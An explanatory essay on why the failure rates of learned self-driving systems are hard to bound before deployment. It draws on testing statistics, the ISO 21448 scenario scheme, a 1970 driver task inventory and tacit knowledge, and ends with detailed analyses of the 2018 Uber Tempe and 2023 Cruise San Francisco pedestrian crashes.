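# Why the error rate of learned driving systems is hard to bound in advance

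## Learned driving systems and what a bound on their error rate would be

A driving system is the set of sensors, software and controls that drives a car without a person steering. It is a learned system if its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Companies run such systems in driverless taxis, and carmakers sell related ones for private cars whose drivers must keep watching the road. A system's error rate, which engineers usually call its failure rate, is the number of harmful failures of a stated severity per mile or per hour of driving.

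Bounding a learned driving system's failure rate means showing, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions, that the rate does not exceed some figure. This is hard before the system is sold or enters service. People drive largely by tacit knowledge, skill they cannot put into rules, so nobody has a complete written account of correct driving to test a system against. The worst failures are also so rare that a test fleet may never encounter one.

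### From sensors to steering

For two decades most developers built driving software as a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), motion sensors and satellite positioning collect raw data. A localisation module matches these data to a stored map to locate the car. The perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the area where the car can drive, and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. The prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The planning module then chooses the car's own path, and the control module turns that path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

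When a person steps off the kerb, perception has to register a pedestrian and not a signpost, prediction has to forecast that the person will cross, planning has to choose to slow down, and control has to brake hard enough. A mistake early in this chain carries through to the later steps, though not every mistake matters. As Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a wrong label in one camera frame may do no harm, while a run of wrong labels over many frames can be dangerous. Prediction tolerates less error, because a small mistake about a pedestrian's path can make the car stop needlessly or fail to stop when it should.

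In the modular design, perception and prediction are commonly done by neural networks. Planning traditionally used hand-written rules, and control used conventional engineering, although developers now use machine learning in planning too.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration, or a path to follow. Developers train all of it together, passing the error in the final output back through every layer so that each part adjusts to the whole driving task. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which Nebot and Berrio Perez say replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. They describe training in two stages. The network first learns to imitate human drivers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to rewards, to train it on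 rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated.

The two designs are more similar than their names suggest. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many current end-to-end systems still contain recognisable internal parts, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene or a forecast of which space other vehicles will occupy. These systems are end-to-end because training ties those parts to the final plan.

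Engineers cannot read the failure rate directly off either design. They can score separate modules against labelled data, but a good detection score is only weakly related to good planning. A single network has less to inspect between input and output, and few written rules to check. Errors can also compound in a network trained to imitate human drivers. Once it drifts a little from what a human would have done, it enters situations that are rare in its training data, where it is more likely to err again. A common test that is easy to run compares the network's planned path with the path a human took in a recording. The recording does not change in response to the network's mistakes, so the test often fails to show whether the car would have recovered from them.

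Collecting more data helps less than one might hope because safety-critical examples are so rare. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary examples in driving data often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods of rebalancing a training set can handle ratios of less than a thousand to one.

### Who drives, and where

A failure matters more when no person is there to correct it. Most regulators and companies use the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineering body SAE International.

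| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
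| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere |

From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, which includes avoiding crashes, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Tesla's supervised product is Level 2 because it needs an attentive driver, however much of the driving it does. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4. A crash at Level 2 usually requires both an error by the system and a lapse by the driver, so the crash record does not give the failure rate of the software alone.

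The "limited conditions" in the table are the operating domain: the roads, speeds, weather and places in which a system is meant to drive. A bound holds only inside that domain. When no driver is aboard, keeping the car inside it falls by default to the driving system, as Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. A sudden snowstorm can put a car outside its operating domain mid-trip, and the car still needs to respond safely.

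Within the domain, verification checks the system against its specification, the written statement of correct behaviour, while validation checks whether the system is safe enough in the real conditions it will meet. A car can pass verification and fail validation because the specification is incomplete. ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, gives the example of an uncommon road sign missing from the specification, which the system therefore cannot process properly.

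### Errors, crashes and injuries

People who argue about "the error rate" often mean different quantities. They may mean how often the system does something wrong, how often a wrong action leads to a crash, or how badly a crash hurts people.

Emergency braking shows the difference. Suppose a system mistakes a road sign for a stopped car and brakes hard once every 5,000 miles. In one in ten of these cases, another car is following closely. The driver behind fails to stop in time in one in twenty of those, and one in fifty of the resulting collisions causes a serious injury. These numbers are invented, but safety engineers use this kind of arithmetic. The system would make an error every 5,000 miles, cause a crash every million miles, and cause a serious injury every 50 million miles.

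Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write this chain as a product:

accepted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. This method is practical because errors are far more common than injuries, so a tester can count errors and calculate injuries from them. But the result is only as accurate as the three probabilities, and these can depend on the system under test. For example, a car that brakes oddly in dense traffic is more likely to have another vehicle close behind it than one that brakes oddly on empty roads. The calculation also normally omits confidence limits for the three probabilities, as Betschinske and colleagues acknowledge. The term "control" was devised with a human driver in mind. In an empty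 car, it can only refer to what other people on the road manage to do, or what the system does to recover from its error.

### Counting rare failures

The simplest model of rare failures treats them as arriving at random, at a constant average rate per mile. This is the Poisson model. If the rate is r and the car drives m miles, the expected number of failures is rm, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

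P(k) = e^(−rm) (rm)^k / k!

A system that fails once per million miles on average has a chance of e^(−1), about 37%, of driving a million miles without a failure. The chance of exactly one failure is also about 37%, of two about 18%, and of three or more about 8%. A million miles without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is any lower than one per million miles. The best single estimate from such a run would be a rate of zero, which is not credible.

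A bound turns the calculation round. Say the highest acceptable rate is one failure per million miles. How far must the car drive without a failure before a system worse than that would have had at most a 5% chance of passing? Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

or about three million miles. An annex to ISO 21448, the standard discussed below, contains the same formula. The 5% describes the test: it limits how often a system that is too dangerous would pass by luck. It does not mean that a system which has passed has a 95% chance of being safe, since that would also depend on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone tested it.

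If a failure occurs at mile 2.5 million, the car has failed the test. The testers cannot make up for it by driving further, because every extra chance to pass makes it more likely that a bad system will pass. They could have planned from the start to allow one failure, but that would have required about 4.7 million miles. In the invented braking example, the rule requires about 15,000 miles without a false braking to support a limit of one in 5,000 miles, but 150 million miles to test the injury rate directly. This difference is why engineers like to count errors instead of injuries. RAND's calculation of how many test miles are needed applies this kind of reasoning to real crash statistics.

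All of this depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in a real test programme. The failure rate has to stay constant, so the system must not change during the test. Yet a serious failure usually leads the developer to modify the software, and Betschinske and colleagues state that a new test must then begin. Miles driven by the old version count towards the new one only if the developer can also show that the change made nothing worse. Driving conditions must not change either. Three million dry miles in Phoenix do not bound the failure rate in a Boston winter, and a test on mostly easy roads gives a bound only for a similar mix of roads. Failures must also be independent, which is doubtful when every car in a fleet runs the same software and meets the same new road layout in the same week.

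### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Engineers might avoid some of the test miles by listing every dangerous situation and testing each one. ISO 21448, the main standard on the subject, treats this as a serious but limited approach. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when nothing is broken, because their perception is too weak or their specification is incomplete. ISO singles out machine learning as a case where this matters. The scheme described here is from the 2022 edition; ISO's project record shows that study of a working draft for a second edition began on 3 July 2026.

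The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it leads the system into hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the system copes, and developers know it | Area 2: developers know the problem and can test a fix |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: the system would cope, though nobody has checked | Area 3: the system would fail, and nobody knows |

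Verification works mainly on area 2 and validation on area 3 (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of each area reflects the number of scenarios in it and not their risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm follows. Developers might fix a thousand rare scenarios and hardly change the failure rate, or miss one common scenario and leave most of the risk in place.

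A list of tests cannot measure area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, because a scenario is no longer unknown once someone writes it down. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety argument for a pedestrian braking system, describes how an unknown hazardous scenario becomes a known one when validation finds it. Developers can then fix it, but they can't tell from the pass rate on the longer list how many hazardous scenarios remain unknown. Hodge and colleagues use language models to invent and refine test scenarios. Such tools can find unknown hazardous scenarios faster, but they don't show how many there were to find.

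Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the SOTIF standard's requirements. They also found that the standard has no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. Developers must still show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that the standard calls for developers to determine how much rare cases contribute to the risk, although nobody can anticipate all such cases in an open operating domain.

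The standard prescribes a statistical solution. A random sample of real driving can provide information about situations that nobody listed, because they appear in it about as often as they do on the road. Good–Turing estimation, a classical method that *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts to machine learning, estimates the total probability of the types that a sample has missed. In its simplest form, it divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a log of 10,000 traffic situations contains 40 types that occur only once, the chance that the next situation is of a new type is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. But most new situations are harmless, and the method does not identify the ones that the system would handle wrongly. Also, 10,000 observations cannot rule out a danger that occurs once in ten million. In Koopman's billion-mile example, such dangers make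 up most of the system's risk.

Bounding the failure rate statistically therefore still requires many miles of driving. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing that mileage, including simulation, tests on selected scenarios and statistics that draw on prior knowledge. By their ratings, which they acknowledge are subjective, several were promising but none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also report that applying the usual calculation for driver assistance to higher levels of automation gives infeasible test distances. A developer about to launch a driverless car therefore has to justify any claimed failure rate with a long list of passed tests, a limited number of real miles on software that keeps changing, and whatever simulation and mathematical argument can add.

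## The 1970 attempt to list everything a driver does

Around 1970, more than 13,000 American high schools taught driving to nearly two million students a year. Researchers trying to find out whether the courses worked had no explicit description of good driving to measure students against. The US road-safety regulator, then called the National Highway Safety Bureau and now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), paid a nonprofit, the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO), to produce one. In *Driver Education Task Analysis*, McKnight and Adams (1970) describe how they identified more than 1,500 driving behaviours and grouped them into 45 tasks, from starting the car to towing a trailer.

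The 1970 inventory is probably the nearest thing to a written specification of what human drivers do. In *Hierarchical task analysis of driving* (2001), Walker, Stanton and Young noted that it was still the only systematic and exhaustive attempt at such a list that researchers cited, but they thought its teaching purpose severely limited its use in research.

### How McKnight and Adams built the list

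McKnight and Adams rejected the obvious method, watching people drive, because observers would spend most of their time on routine driving and might never see some rare but critical behaviours. The driving they did see might be bad, and they could not observe a driver's perceptions or decisions. Much the same objections apply to the recordings of human driving that developers now use to train networks.

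The analysis took place mostly on paper. McKnight and Adams searched about 600 publications for any characteristic of the driver, car, road, traffic or surroundings that could create a situation a driver must respond to. They found nearly 1,300, then cut the number to about 1,000 by merging equivalents, such as six-lane and eight-lane highways. They worked out what each characteristic required of a driver, and then looked at combinations, because a snow-covered hill requires things of a driver that neither snow nor a hill requires alone.

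The number of combinations grows very quickly:

- 1,000 characteristics make 499,500 pairs.
- They make about 166 million sets of three.
- They make about 41 billion sets of four.

There were too many combinations to check one by one, so McKnight and Adams first compared whole categories and dropped those that seemed unlikely to interact, such as internal engine parts and traffic signals. They expected only a small fraction of the pairs to matter and thought their work supported this, though they made no count. They also considered sets of three and, in a few cases, four, but judged situations involving larger sets too specific and too unlikely to be worth considering. Stopping there is sensible when designing a driving course but less so for a safety specification, because very many unlikely situations can add up to a large risk.

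McKnight and Adams also wanted to know which behaviours mattered most. They lacked the data to calculate this, so they had 94 driver educators, police, licensing officials and other specialists rank the behaviours. The specialists' rankings agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Behaviours involving alcohol and drugs, skids and overtaking came near the top, and trip planning came last. But the rankings contain no failure rates, and McKnight and Adams warned that some of the agreement probably came from popular assumptions with no factual basis.

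### What the entries leave to judgement

The section on overtaking begins with instructions an engineer could test. The driver "looks along roadside for passing control signs" and does not pass where a sign forbids it. The entry "judges available passing distance", a few lines later, names a skill without explaining how to perform it. Copying ordinary drivers would not provide a reliable method, because they consistently underestimate the distance they need, according to a note on the facing page. At 50 miles per hour, more than three-quarters of their estimates were dangerous.

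McKnight and Adams tried to add numerical standards, but the driver educators who reviewed the drafts strongly opposed them. The educators believed they could judge a student's driving better by considering the circumstances than by applying a single arbitrary figure. For example, drivers are advised to avoid abrupt steering on a slippery road, but how abrupt is too abrupt depends on the friction of the surface, the state of the tyres, the weight of the car and the slope. In the end, McKnight and Adams set no general performance standards.

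A machine removes part of this difficulty. Human drivers can't measure their acceleration, which is one reason McKnight and Adams thought numerical limits would be of little use to them. A car can measure it many times a second, and engineers can write precise limits for its steering and braking. They find it much harder to write rules for predicting what other people are about to do.

The inventory lists ten pedestrian activities, including jaywalking, lying in the roadway and pushing a vehicle. It does not include "about to cross", which a driver cannot simply see. Researchers at NC State University define a pedestrian's "situated intent" as the intention to cross before the car arrives, in a situation that keeps changing. Someone standing at the kerb may be waiting for a bus, or may cross only if the car slows. Road-design guidance from the National Academies describes pedestrians looking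 for acknowledgement from drivers and judging the gap in traffic, while drivers slow in case someone steps out from in front of another vehicle. Whether a person is about to cross can therefore depend on what the car does next, which a label on a single camera frame cannot capture.

McKnight and Adams could leave such things out because they were writing for people. They remarked that an experienced driver "more closely resembles the supplier than the consumer" of this kind of information. Later lists for machines have similar gaps. The Daily Herald reported that NHTSA had suggested 28 "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, and that Waymo tested its cars on 19 more. One of NHTSA's competencies is responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. An engineer can't learn from the competency's name how a car should distinguish such a person from someone waving to a friend.

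### Why drivers cannot complete the list

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of this problem. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and his main example was recognising a face. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he had discussed cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and the curve has to be tighter at low speed. In simplified form, for a lean angle θ, speed v and gravitational acceleration g, the radius R of the curve satisfies

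1/R = g tan θ / v²

Cyclists follow this rule closely enough to stay upright, but few could state it, and memorising it would not help a beginner much.

Guy Wallis, Astros Chatziastros and Heinrich Bülthoff (2002) asked people in a driving simulator to change lanes, and in some trials removed the view of the road during the manoeuvre. To change lanes, a driver must turn the wheel towards the new lane, then past the centre to the other side to straighten the car, and then back to the centre. Without the view, participants made the first turn and brought the wheel back to the centre, but left out the turn the other way. On a real road they would have continued diagonally and driven off it. They changed lanes normally when they could see the road, so they could perform the manoeuvre without having a correct plan of it that they could carry out blind.

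Practice also makes parts of driving automatic, so they need little attention. David Shinar, Mireille Meir and Ilan Ben-Shoham (1998) had novice and experienced drivers drive through a city centre, some in manual cars and some in automatics, and tested how many road signs they noticed. Novices noticed fewer signs in the manual cars. Among experienced drivers the type of gearbox made no difference, presumably because changing gear no longer distracted them from the road. Many drivers have had the related experience of waiting for an item on the radio and realising, after something happened in traffic, that they had missed it. Asking experts for their rules is therefore a poor way to discover a skill that they no longer attend to.

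Experts can write down some of the rules that people follow without being able to state them. Physicists can explain how a cyclist balances, and control engineers can write equations for a lane change. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes balancing on a bicycle, which is a matter of physics, from riding it in traffic, which depends on social conventions that vary by place and change over time. Most of what is missing from the 1970 list is social knowledge.

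The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation of why people underestimate such skills. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is much more recent, so the older skills feel effortless and people don't notice how complicated they are. Drivers rely on those older skills, although cars are far too recent for people to have evolved to drive them. Moravec's comparison is out of date because neural networks now handle much of the perception in driverless cars, but it still helps explain why people find these skills so hard to describe.

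### One stop sign and a person beside it

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that most drivers would handle without thinking. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a permanent stop sign. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to show "slow".

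Suppose engineers begin with the rule "stop at a stop sign, then go when the way is clear". At the roadworks, the car stops, detects an empty lane and drives into it, although the worker has just given that lane to oncoming traffic. The engineers add an exception: if a person is holding the pole, wait until the sign turns. Now a pedestrian leaning on a permanent stop sign can hold up the car until the pedestrian leaves. The engineers add another exception for poles fixed in the ground, so the car has to identify those poles. Koopman suggests several cues for this, all of which can mislead.

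| Cue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base of the pole rests on the road surface | Worker's sign | The worker may stand on the verge, or parked cars may hide the base |
| High-visibility clothing | Worker | Cyclists wear it too, and a worker may have taken it off |
| Construction zone in view | Worker's sign | The work may be round a corner, or next to a permanent stop sign |
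| Usual type and position of pole for a permanent sign | Permanent sign | Crews sometimes put up temporary signs in the usual places |
| Stop sign on the stored map | Permanent sign | The map may be wrong, or the worker may be standing at a mapped junction |

Even if each cue were either present or absent, five cues would give 32 combinations. The engineers would also need rules for a worker who lowers the sign and waves cars through by hand, and for one who leans on a permanent sign during a break. Koopman adds more variants. A crossing guard's paddle means stop when held out, but not when hanging at the guard's side. A student may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. School buses have folding stop signs, which feature in Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones.

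McKnight and Adams's list of about 1,000 characteristics covers roadworks with the single word "construction" and includes "working in roadway" among the pedestrian activities. A human reader can picture the worker with the sign from these entries. A machine has to deal with a combination of five characteristics (person, pole, sign, clothing and roadworks), and McKnight and Adams stopped at combinations of four.

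### What learning from examples changes

Developers can avoid writing these rules by training a network on examples. If the training data contain enough encounters of both kinds and what good drivers did in them, training adjusts the network until its output differs between the two scenes. The network may rely on many faint cues that no engineer would have thought to list. This large advance lets developers automate skills that drivers cannot explain.

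But a trained network leaves engineers with less to test against. A written rule such as "wait until the sign turns" is an instruction to the car and a standard for judging it, and a trained network contains no such rule. Testers can collect a thousand scenes of workers holding stop signs, ask people to mark the right response to each and count the network's errors. A good score is evidence about similar scenes. If every worker in the training and test scenes wore a high-visibility vest, the network might have learned to respond to the vest, and testers would not find out until it met a worker without one.

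Developers still write down some of what a driver must do. Waymo (2020) describes identifying legal requirements and building them into its system, and studying road rules and "driving customs" before its cars enter a new area. For example, schools put temporary signs in the roadway in Arizona but not in California. Engineers can also try to define safe driving formally, as Mobileye did in an attempt to replace test miles with proof.

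Law and custom can disagree, however. Koopman and Widen cite the recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which is illegal, though many human drivers do it. Koopman also mentions the "Pittsburgh Left", a local custom in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green. A network trained on recordings from Pittsburgh might learn to do this, and someone would have to decide whether to count it as an error.

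Koopman and Widen read the safety standard ISO 26262 as assuming that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design. Even ISO 21448 presumes that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. The 1970 attempt gives reason to doubt that they can do so for driving in general, although it may be possible on a few simple roads.

Testers can bound the crash rate without a complete specification, since a crash is fairly easy to recognise. Counting the errors that come before crashes can take fewer test miles, because those errors are much more frequent, but testers need a complete specification, or at least a reliable human judge, to identify them. Without either, they lose much of that reduction in test miles.

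### The comparison with a driving test

A natural objection is that people don't have a specification either. In Britain, a learner passes a theory test, reads a number plate from 20 metres away and drives for about 40 minutes with an examiner. The learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass. Nobody asks for a bound on the learner's failure rate, so it can seem unfair to require one for a machine.

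The usual reply is that a driving examiner can take a great deal for granted. A 17-year-old has spent years learning to see objects, predict what people will do and avoid getting hurt. The examiner doesn't check whether the candidate can tell a child from a picture of a child, because practically everyone who can see well enough to read the number plate can. Forty minutes is enough to sample what varies between learners, such as mirror use and knowledge of the rules. A network could drive perfectly for those 40 minutes and still lack an ability that no examiner would think to check.

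People also have ways of coping with new situations. Koopman describes drivers muddling through, sometimes just by sensing that something is wrong and reducing the risk while they work out what to do. Machine learning systems tend to be over-confident in such situations. Robotaxi companies partly make up for this with remote staff who can help when a car signals for it, but this works only if the car detects that it needs help. Koopman argues that, except in tightly limited conditions, robotaxis are not yet viable without these staff.

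I would not lean on the driving test too heavily even for people, though.

Newly licensed drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. Governments know roughly how often people crash because they have decades of records covering millions of drivers, and the driving test adds very little to that knowledge. A new driving system has no such record at launch.

### The human driver as a legal standard

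Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty in defining good driving, and they too have used a human driver as the standard. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, as amended, defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act doesn't list what such a driver does. Courts decide that case by case, using their own knowledge of driving and the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road.

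The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this approach to machines. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer overall.

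This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also harder to quantify, because crash statistics cover all drivers and police reports don't reliably show which of them were careful and competent. Anyone testing a driving system against the statutory standard first has to estimate how often a careful and competent driver would crash.

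## Two crashes that turned on unstated assumptions

A careful and competent driver knows things that nobody thinks to put in a driving manual, and engineers can leave the same things out of a driving system. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman 5.6 seconds after its sensors first detected her. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath.

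### Tempe, second by second

The woman in Tempe was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, according to KPBS (2019). At about 10 p.m. she was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from data that the car recorded.

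Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The label usually gave the object a typical goal, so the software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the tracking history.

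| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
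| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal attached to it led the software to predict that she would move along the next lane instead of across the road.

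The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software held back from braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not warn the operator when the pause began.

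After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing only the pause, which has had much of the attention, would have helped less than one might expect, because Uber also limited how hard the car could brake and how fast braking could build up. Braking was capped at 7 m/s² and could increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds. The car had only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph if the car had started braking at once. With the higher build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the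 low twenties.

Predicting Herzberg's path earlier would have made far more difference. Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

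### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The operator looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

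Uber had made such a lapse more likely and removed safeguards that might have compensated for it. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, although Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the previous year. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

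The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing to the crash, along with Arizona's light supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The operator's lapse also matters for estimating failure rates. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people monitor automation badly and are worse at noticing its failures when they are rare. A tester who measures what share of the software's errors operators catch therefore cannot assume that this share will stay the same once the software improves.

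### San Francisco, second by second

Cruise (2024) released two outside reports on its crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes.

The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two reports and found that the Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived.

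A Nissan with a human driver then hit her in the next lane, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's software had already predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. But its planning module checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

The woman tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before impact. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

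Exponent thought a good driver probably could not have avoided her. People typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. A computer can respond faster, and Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have avoided contact altogether. Koopman emphasizes this because the industry advertises quick reactions as a main advantage of its cars. The criticism is fair, but avoiding contact would have required an almost instant response to a very strange event.

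The car's response to the collision is harder to excuse. Its software chose that response partly according to which side of the car had been hit, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying so close to the front that the car hid all but a raised leg from the lidar sensors. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

Because of that mistake, the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but the stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout.

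The car stopped again because one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. The software never determined that someone was underneath. Koopman notes that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

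The Cruise car pulled over because its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. Unlike in Tempe, the wrong label does not explain the error. Exponent concluded that the unsteady classification played no part in the decision to pull over, because Cruise's collision software treated anything the car hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

The woman survived, as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

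### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, the staff at those briefings planned to rely on a 45-second video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed the regulators, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead.

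California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems in 950 cars. By January 2024 its chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

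The briefings matter because outsiders who want to estimate a company's failure rate depend on how the company describes its crashes. If the description leaves out the dragging, this crash looks like one that a hit-and-run driver caused and a robotaxi could hardly have avoided.

### What a driver would have known

A person driving towards Herzberg might at first have mistaken her for a cyclist or not recognised what she was. On realising that she was on foot, the driver would not have lost track of which way she had been moving. People assume without thinking about it that an object stays the same object when they change their minds about what it is. The assumption is so basic that a driving instructor would never think to teach it.

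Uber's engineers would have learned from the 1970 inventory to expect a jaywalker like Herzberg, but not that their software needed to keep track of where she had been.

The San Francisco crash involved a different piece of missing knowledge, which is that a driver who hits someone should find out where that person is before moving the car. The law has a similar rule, which requires drivers to stop after a crash that injures someone. The Cruise car did stop, which satisfies a literal reading of the rule, but only for a twentieth of a second. The rule doesn't give the reason for stopping, though most people can work it out. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

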